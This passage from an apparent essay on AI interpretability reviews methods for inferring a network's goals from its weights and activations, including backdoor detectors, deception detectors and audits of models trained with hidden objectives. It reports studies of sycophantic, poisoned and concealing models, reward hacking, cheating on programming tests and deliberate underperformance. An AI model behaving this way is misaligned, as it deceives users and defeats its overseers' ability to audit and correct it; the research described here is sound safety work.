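Unlike labelling a unit from dataset examples, the method needs no photographs, but it still runs the network on inputs that the program generates. Someone can work out the best input from the weights only for very simple units. A unit with weights 1, −2 and 1 on three neighbouring inputs between 0 and 1 is most active when they are 1, 0 and 1. This pattern is a dark line on a light background if the numbers represent brightness, or a pause between two sounds if they represent loudness. The picture's content therefore comes from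 the image format and the viewer. The method would produce the same picture for Visua and Twin Visua, so it could not show which of them tracked edges and which tracked shadows.

A feature visualisation may also correctly show what would excite a unit most and still mislead about what the unit responds to in ordinary images. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the networks handled natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process these synthetic images very differently from photographs, and proved that the method is reliable only for a very small class of functions.

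### Language models that read raw weights

Since late 2026, researchers have used general-purpose language models to describe networks from their weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text and asked which game the network had learned. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. It answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence, and it was right about all four networks of this kind.

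The prompt contained part of the answer, because each input belonged to a grid cell and a labelled channel, such as "agent" or "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to plot the size of the weights leaving each cell. In Breakout, the map for the agent channel has a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the map for moving objects shows the maze. Goedecke thinks a person could name most of the games from these pictures.

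Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explain why the maps look like this. An input that is never active during training keeps its small initial weights, so the weights show where each kind of object appeared. They also trained networks on three more games. Astra recovered the board layout in all three but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the agent hits a mole by choosing the "no-op" action. Astra found all nine holes but interpreted "no-op" as an action the agent avoids, so it missed how the agent gets its rewards.

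In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined the weights of networks whose inputs were the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. The prompt did not say what any byte held. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the few bytes with unusually large weights and, for Pong and Breakout, matched them with published tables it remembered. For example, it recalled that byte 99 in Breakout holds the ball's horizontal position. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it remembered no table that fitted them and was wrong in all five attempts. Kundu therefore describes finding the bytes as reading weights and naming them as recall.

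Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the effect of changing the encoding by reordering the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The usual class list has vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Ahmed moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy at 82%. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, but it named the classes from the standard list, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For instance, it took the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse.

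This was a single run, but the argument's first premise predicts this mistake. The grouping was still correct after the reordering, but the names were not. Claude made the same point about another CIFAR-10 network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." In a network that classified satellite photographs almost perfectly, it noticed that a "dark green" feature favoured one output and called that output "frog", when it actually stood for trees. Ahmed concludes that the reader supplies the meaning of the structure found in the network.

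### Names without a token list

Two results are harder to explain as reading off an encoding. In one, Takehi and colleagues took three small language models that process text one character at a time and removed the tables that connect them to their characters. Astra had only the middle layers, which it could analyse with Python but not run. In all six attempts, it correctly identified whether the training text was computer code, Japanese in Roman letters or English.

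Kundu repeated this with Claude and similar models. In all 15 runs, Claude found the attention head that copies earlier text but answered "English", which was right in only five. It estimated that the model of computer code used 75 to 100 different characters and the others 26 to 38, but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. A better reader could have used that clue, much as a codebreaker can recognise the language of an enciphered letter from how often each symbol occurs.

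Astra's success therefore supports the reply that rich enough structure narrows down what a network is about. Astra still needed outside knowledge of what code, Japanese and English are like, and its success does not extend to identifying any single character. If someone trained a second model from matching starting weights on the same English text, with every letter consistently replaced by another, its middle layers would be identical to the first model's. A reader who had only those layers could not tell which model was trained on plain English and which on the cipher.

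The second result concerns a network for Breakout whose weights Astra chose itself, without any training. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Claude and to a separate session of Astra. Both translated it into Python programs that matched its outputs in every board situation, even when they had no information about the game. Claude also correctly named the ball, the trail behind it and the paddle, using the network's structure and its general knowledge of games. The network was unusually easy to read, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero.

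The names could still suggest the wrong goal. When the two models did have the rules of Breakout, neither found any connection between the network and the bricks a player is supposed to destroy. The network works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. "It plays Breakout" is true, but someone who inferred from that that the network aims to break bricks would be describing the game's purpose rather than anything in the weights.

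### Finding the sycophantic model

One of Kundu's experiments involves something close to a goal that an auditor might care about. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models on questions where the user suggests an answer. In each pair, one model learned to answer correctly and the other learned to give whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had to identify the sycophantic model.

Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar task using only the weights. Claude was also given the embedding table and vocabulary, and it succeeded in all six attempts. Using a form of vocabulary projection, it found that late attention heads in one model copied answer labels such as "A" and "B" much more strongly. It reasoned that a sycophant has to repeat the user's letter. But an honest model also has to produce a letter, and Claude was only 70% to 75% confident.

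In a second phase, Claude could run the models on questions it wrote and see which words each attention head attended to. It found heads that attended to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. Kundu tested the heads on 200 other questions and confirmed this behavior for every head Claude named in this phase, but for none it had named from the weights. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier claims were about copying and the test measured attention.

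Claude therefore identified the right model without running it, but the word "sycophantic" came from the question, and the meaning of the labels came from the vocabulary. The six successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only three pairs. A model that repeats the user's answer may not be aiming for the user's approval. A user who liked being corrected would reveal the difference, but Claude's analysis gives no evidence about what the model would do in that case.

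### Readers trained on labelled examples

Other researchers train an adapter that lets a model describe changes to its own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 altered versions of a language model. Each was trained to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message contained a secret code. They then trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions, so that a version with it added would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

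On the 100 remaining versions of one model, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for the same question without the adapter. The method worked almost as well when a different kind of trigger hid the topic, but it did not carry over to a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22. When they tested each adapter on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about the same as with no adapter. An adapter trained to name the secret codes got none of 100 right for any of the five models they tried.

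This method needs no example of the hidden behaviour, but it does run the altered model on an English question. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets weights or activations. The connection with topics comes from the training examples, for which the researchers chose each topic and then made a model to fit it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies a similar method to 56 models with concerning hidden behaviours. An automated investigator with such an adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. Other researchers made these models, so training on varied examples seems to help an adapter with unfamiliar cases.

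In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read another network's weights without running that network. In a first experiment, the model computed a tiny network's output for a given input with 99% accuracy. It did the multiplications itself, while ordinary code handled the other steps. This amounts to running the network on a different machine, so it would give an auditor the same kind of behavioural evidence as running the network directly.

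Kabra and colleagues' second reader looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, by answering questions about signs of abnormality in the weights. They trained it on ten harmless kinds of defect and no backdoors. Given one network with a common type of backdoor and one without, it rated the first as more suspicious 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across four types of backdoor, the figure was 81%. At a setting that caught 94% of backdoors of the common type, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. The tested networks had only about 2,000 weights.

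A suspicious pattern in the weights does not show what the hidden behaviour is. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two language models had been poisoned, and it was right in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. The poisoned model produced gibberish after a certain keyword, but Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. It noticed that some rare tokens had unusual embeddings and took them for the trigger, though they were probably a by-product of the gibberish.

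### What a failure to read weights can show

Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers for raw weights also learned from labelled networks, but they did no better than chance. Each network had to separate the two clusters of random points in one of two pairs, and the clusters had different means and variances.

A one-input example shows why the result is hard to interpret. A network that classifies points by the sign of *wx* + *b* has its boundary at *x* = −*b*/*w*, so the weights (1, −2) and (5, −10) both put the boundary at 2. If one task has clusters around 0 and 4 and the other around 10 and 14, the boundaries will be near 2 and 12, and a reader who calculates −*b*/*w* can tell the networks apart. A classifier that reads the weights and fails here has not found the right calculation. But if one task has clusters around 0 and 4 and the other around 1 and 3, the same network can do both, and no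 reader could tell from its weights which task it was trained on.

The form in which a reader receives the weights can therefore matter a great deal. *W2T* (2026) addresses this problem for adapters, which store each change to a model as a product of two matrices. Many pairs of matrices give the same product, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12. *W2T* converts all such pairs to one standard form before training a reader, and reports strong results in predicting an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights alone. Kabra and colleagues also cite Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), who predicted networks' performance from simple statistics of their weights and explained at least 98% of the variation.

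These successes show that some properties can be read from raw weights, but most of them concern properties that relabelling does not affect. Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that much of this research has tried to recover training settings and test performance. Renaming a network's classes from animals to vehicles, for example, does not change its accuracy as long as the answer key changes too. Claude's best results also concerned such properties. It recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks and worked out that one of Ahmed's had received about three training updates.

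### Running the network and knowing the encoding

The methods differ in whether anyone has to run the network, but each gets its names from somewhere other than the weights.

| Method | Does anyone run the network? | Where the names come from |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | No | The token list and a reader who knows the language |
| Projection onto chosen words | Only the original model | The researchers' candidate words |
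| Feature visualisation | Yes, many times | The image format and a viewer |
| Language models reading raw weights | No | Labels in the prompt, remembered tables and general knowledge |
| Adapters that describe a change | Yes, on a question | Labelled examples of altered models |
| Readers that look for backdoors | No | No names, only signs of abnormality |

Researchers can do without an encoding only for findings that are not about outside objects, such as which head copies earlier text or whether a network is untrained. General knowledge can sometimes replace an encoding, as it did when Claude recognised the paddle, but it can easily supply the wrong encoding, as Ahmed's reordered network shows.

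Vocabulary projection is still a problem for the argument's conclusion as stated. Using the token list, Dar and colleagues could say what some of GPT-2's internal weights were about before recording any activations. They later ran 60 film reviews through the model to check whether the words from its most active weights resembled the words from its activations, and to some extent they did. In some cases, therefore, an encoding and the weights together can replace evidence from the network's responses.

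An auditor usually has a language model's token list, but that list only links numbers to words. If projection showed that the model's planning depended on weights associated with "backup", the auditor would know which word to investigate. What produces the model's input and what happens to its output would determine whether its goal concerned a particular file on the server, any file of that name, or only text about backups.

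## Whether needing inputs means needing behavioural tests

Auditors look inside a system because it may recognise a behavioural test and behave well in it. If they have to give the system inputs to interpret its states, whether they might as well just watch its behaviour depends on which inputs they need. Showing an agent pictures of coins is different from leaving it in charge of a server with a reason to misbehave.

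### The case that internal evidence only repeats behavioural evidence

1. A system has a goal only in so far as attributing the goal to it helps to explain and predict its behaviour.
2. Before treating an internal state as a sign of a goal, a researcher needs examples in which the system has the goal and examples in which it does not.
3. Nobody can sort these examples except by the system's behaviour.

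Conclusion: internal evidence about goals adds nothing to behavioural evidence.

The opening claim comes from a philosophical view called interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, without consciousness or intelligence.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a version of interpretationism and gives good reasons to accept the rest of the argument. A deception detector would show, perhaps from a model's activations, that the model was trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To find out whether a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

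Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking clearly sceptical and seeing whether the dog keeps whining. The same uncertainty applies to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. A detector built from its activations might detect only the name.

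Researchers often stage scenarios to get examples of deception, but a model may treat them as fiction. In one scenario, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents after a possible breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and expressionless face, as a novelist would. A researcher who labelled this run "deceptive" and looked for a matching internal state might find one that represents writing fiction rather than deceiving.

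Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its own identity. Someone who compared this answer with Gemini's usual one would have wrongly labelled it a lie.

We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so its actions alone are consistent with many combinations of the two.

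One objection is that systems can behave alike for different reasons. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to people's unintentional cues. Grzankowski concludes that researchers need to look at how a system produces its answers. But investigators discovered what Hans was doing through behavioural tests, which showed that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer. Internal evidence would have been most useful before anyone thought to test him with a questioner who didn't know it.

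### The case that ordinary inputs are enough

1. A researcher can learn what a state responds to from ordinary inputs, some of which contain the object.
2. The weights show how states combine to produce an output, even in combinations that have never occurred.
3. The dangerous or rare situations in which a goal would show are new combinations of things found in ordinary inputs.

Conclusion: a researcher can work out what a system would do in such a situation without putting the system in it.

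This argument is compatible with interpretationism, which concerns what makes it true that a system has a goal. A glass is fragile only if it would break when dropped, but an engineer can learn this from its structure without dropping it. Smith and colleagues ground beliefs and goals in predictions of "how an agent would behave in counterfactual situations". The weights and the encoding determine much of that behaviour whether or not anyone observes it. Even if goals depend on behaviour, then, it does not follow that anyone has to run behavioural tests to discover them.

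The need for sorted examples is a more serious obstacle, but mainly for researchers who look for a single state that signals the goal itself. Anyone can check whether a picture contains a coin, but nothing visible in an ordinary input shows that a model intends to deceive. Chalmers makes the related point that it is not obvious how to train a probe to detect goals without independent information about them. The second argument avoids this problem by labelling only objects and using the weights to determine what the system does about them.

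Williams and colleagues hold that internal structure explains behaviour only once researchers have confirmed its role by observing effects on the system's outputs. This is a reason to collect some behavioural evidence, but researchers can collect it using harmless inputs.

The second argument would fail completely for some other systems. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that stores its reply to every question in a large table. We might call some of its replies deceptive, but the program would contain only stored replies, with no state common to the deceptive ones for a researcher to label.

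### A prediction from two labelled states

Suppose a small game-playing agent computes a score for moving right, and its weights give the formula 3*F* − 5*G*, where *F* and *G* are internal states. A researcher runs the agent on ordinary frames from the game. *F* is 1 when a coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and *G* is 1 when there is a wall to the right and 0 otherwise. No frame contains both a coin and a wall.

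| Coin visible | Wall to the right | *F* | *G* | Score for moving right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | Observed |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 3 | Observed |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | −5 | Observed |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | −2 | Calculated |

Someone who had only the three observed scores could also get −2 by adding 3 and −5, but they could equally suppose that a wall overrides everything else, which would give −5. Someone who also had the weights would have a reason to add.

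The calculation starts from the values of *F* and *G*, not from the pixels, so it is not the same as running the agent on paper. Nobody has to construct a frame with a coin and a wall, which is a great advantage when the frame stands for something dangerous. But the calculation requires assuming that such a frame would make both states equal to 1.

That assumption fails if the labels are not stable. *F* might respond to yellow against open sky. A coin in front of a wall would then leave *F* at 0, and the score would be −5. Or *F* might respond more strongly to larger coins. If a large coin raised *F* to 2, the score would be 1, and the prediction would have the wrong sign.

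Labels in real networks can fail in similar ways. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Anyone who labelled the edited state "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would have made some correct predictions and some wrong ones.

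The prediction also assumes that no other terms matter. Suppose the network contains a third state, *H* = max(0, *F* + *G* − 1), and the full formula is 3*F* − 5*G* + 4*H*. *H* is 0 in all three observed cases, so it has no effect on those outputs. With both a coin and a wall, *H* is 1 and the score is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2.

A researcher who checked every connection into the score would find *H* in the weights, so weights can reveal a term that ordinary runs miss. This is much harder in a large network, where thousands of states may affect one output. Some of those states may also depend on a state that no ordinary input has activated, as can happen with a backdoor, and that state would have no label.

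A correct score alone does not predict the agent's move. If staying still scores −3 and jumping scores −4, an agent that picks the highest score will still move right. The positive weight on *F* also does not show that coins are the agent's goal, because a simple reflex could have the same formula.

The example also depends on having ordinary frames that show the coin and the wall separately, which CoinRun's training levels did not provide.

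### Predictions that researchers went on to test

In an early real case, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). They ran a million photographs from its training set through the network and recorded the activations at one random place in each. They then averaged similar activations, generated a picture of what would produce each average, and estimated how much each average raised or lowered the score for every class.

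When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a pattern that favoured the shark. Its picture resembled white teeth and a pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball, and the class it favoured most was "baseball". This suggested that a baseball might make the network mistake a whale for a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

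Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 images of the relevant class and compared them with patches of random noise, to check whether a patch worked only by covering part of the picture. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan was less effective at lowering the "frying pan" score, which the researchers found unsurprising because the noodle pattern favoured "wok" over "frying pan" only slightly.

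The researchers had found a surprising weakness using ordinary photographs. But the patches failed in most images, so other features often mattered, and the researchers could learn how often the patches failed only by running the network on the altered images. Carter and colleagues studied one network and warned that many pairs of classes do not yield such a patch.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a more exact prediction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that the remaining connections were easier to follow. In one task, the model had to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two.

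They traced the model's method to a circuit with seven parts and four connections. One state detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this state over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model adds a second closing bracket only when there are two opening brackets. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model treats the nested list as a simple one.

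Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on longer lists and confirmed it. The same trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights were mostly nonzero. On short lists, a researcher could reasonably have labelled the averaged state "nesting depth". The weights showed that the state also depends on list length, so the label would stop being accurate on longer lists.

Their results also illustrate the difficulties in the worked example. In another circuit, which closes quotation marks, four components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit used only nine of them. When the researchers checked that circuit's states on the full range of training text, only some kept a single meaning.

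Neither case involved a goal, and both predictions were safe to test. An auditor worried about a dangerous situation might have to rely on a method's record in harmless ones. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple deception might work on strategic deception. They worry that nobody can yet demonstrate this, because researchers have no examples of strategic deception that they are confident about.

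### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which extended the approach to many more models.

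AuditBench contains 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. An automated investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Three of the tools read activations while the model processed 50 generic prompts, so they needed inputs, but not ones written to bring out the particular behaviour.

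With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was purely behavioural: it had a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that used internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

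One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Researchers usually name these features from the inputs that activate them. Chalmers notes that Claude did some of this naming in an early study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Those labels therefore depend on what Claude recognises in the inputs, and on whether other inputs also activate the feature.

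The autoencoder clearly helped the investigator with a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which found features about AI governance. These features led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias. Two of the purely behavioural tools did better, with 15 successes each.

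In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder found features about programming competitions, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

AuditBench's comparison is somewhat unfair to internal evidence, because Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that every model displayed its hidden behaviour when given suitable prompts. Such a benchmark could not include a goal that shows only in situations nobody is willing to stage. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which behavioural access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

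Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give stronger support to the view that ordinary inputs are enough in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, each given extra training on a narrow subject. They ran the original and trained versions of each model on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and subtracted the original version's activations from the trained version's. They then converted the average difference into words. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

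An automated investigator with these results identified the broad aim of the training for 82% of the models without sending them any prompts. An investigator without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed answers, the success rates were 24% and 1%.

The successful investigator did have some behavioural evidence. Minder and colleagues had also added the difference to each model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The investigator saw the altered answers, which for one model were about cats. But the requests did not need to be about cats, and an auditor could use the same ones for every model.

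The method works less well when training is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the investigators' average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Training a model for general conversation left little or no detectable trace. Knowing the subject of a model's training is also different from knowing its goal, since a model that has learned false facts about baking need not have the goal of getting people to bake.

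*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that even when researchers have found a mechanism for deception, they may not know whether the objective came from training, a prompt or the program around the model. If one of these explains the behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence of a further objective of the model's own. The AuditBench models, for instance, were prompted to play a fictional model called PRISM-4. An auditor would want to know whether a hidden loyalty belonged to that role or would persist under another prompt.

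### Interpreting a system from scratch

Donald Davidson proposed "radical interpretation" in 1973. The interpreter starts with no knowledge of a person's beliefs, desires or language and may use only behaviour as evidence. Lewis's version and Chalmers's adaptation of it to AI, both described earlier, also allow facts about a system's internal workings, history and surroundings.

Chalmers wants to use these facts for what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a door is open or wanting it to be open. His long-term aim is a "thought log" of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

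Theories of content would provide the rules for deriving such a log from the computational facts. Chalmers says most of these rules concern either the information a state carries or how the system uses it. One rule about use is, roughly, that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. In the worked example, the labels "coin visible" and "wall to the right" come from the information the states carry, and the weights 3 and −5 are evidence about how the system uses it.

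Chalmers thinks that combining information and use is more promising than relying on either alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. He acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory. Existing methods also have trouble with goals. Causal tracing, the method behind the Eiffel Tower experiment, tests one supposed fact at a time, and researchers have so far applied it only to something like belief. Sparse autoencoder features correspond to single concepts more often than to whole propositions.

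An auditor who does not know what a model's input channels connect to often lacks outside facts. For such cases, Chalmers suggests falling back on narrower descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". These descriptions might be enough to predict what a system will do, but they would not tell the auditor which liquid would satisfy its goal.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that even complete evidence may not single out one set of beliefs and goals. If interpreting a system means finding the attitudes that make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may fit equally well. A thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either give up this approach or justify stricter rules for it.

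Internal evidence can remove some of these alternatives. Suppose an agent gives a route a score of 4.5. It might be 90% confident of finding a coin that it values at 5, or 50% confident of finding one that it values at 9. If the network stores the confidence and the value separately, a researcher could label the confidence using ordinary inputs and find that it is 0.9. If it stores only the product, its internals do not favour either description.

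Smith and colleagues think that some of this uncertainty may never go away. Someone who says they left their keycard at home might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which. These descriptions would often lead to the same predictions, but to different ones if the person went home and had to choose where to look first. If a model faced the same choice, an auditor who could label the states involved might be able to calculate its choice from the weights, and otherwise would have to watch where it looks.
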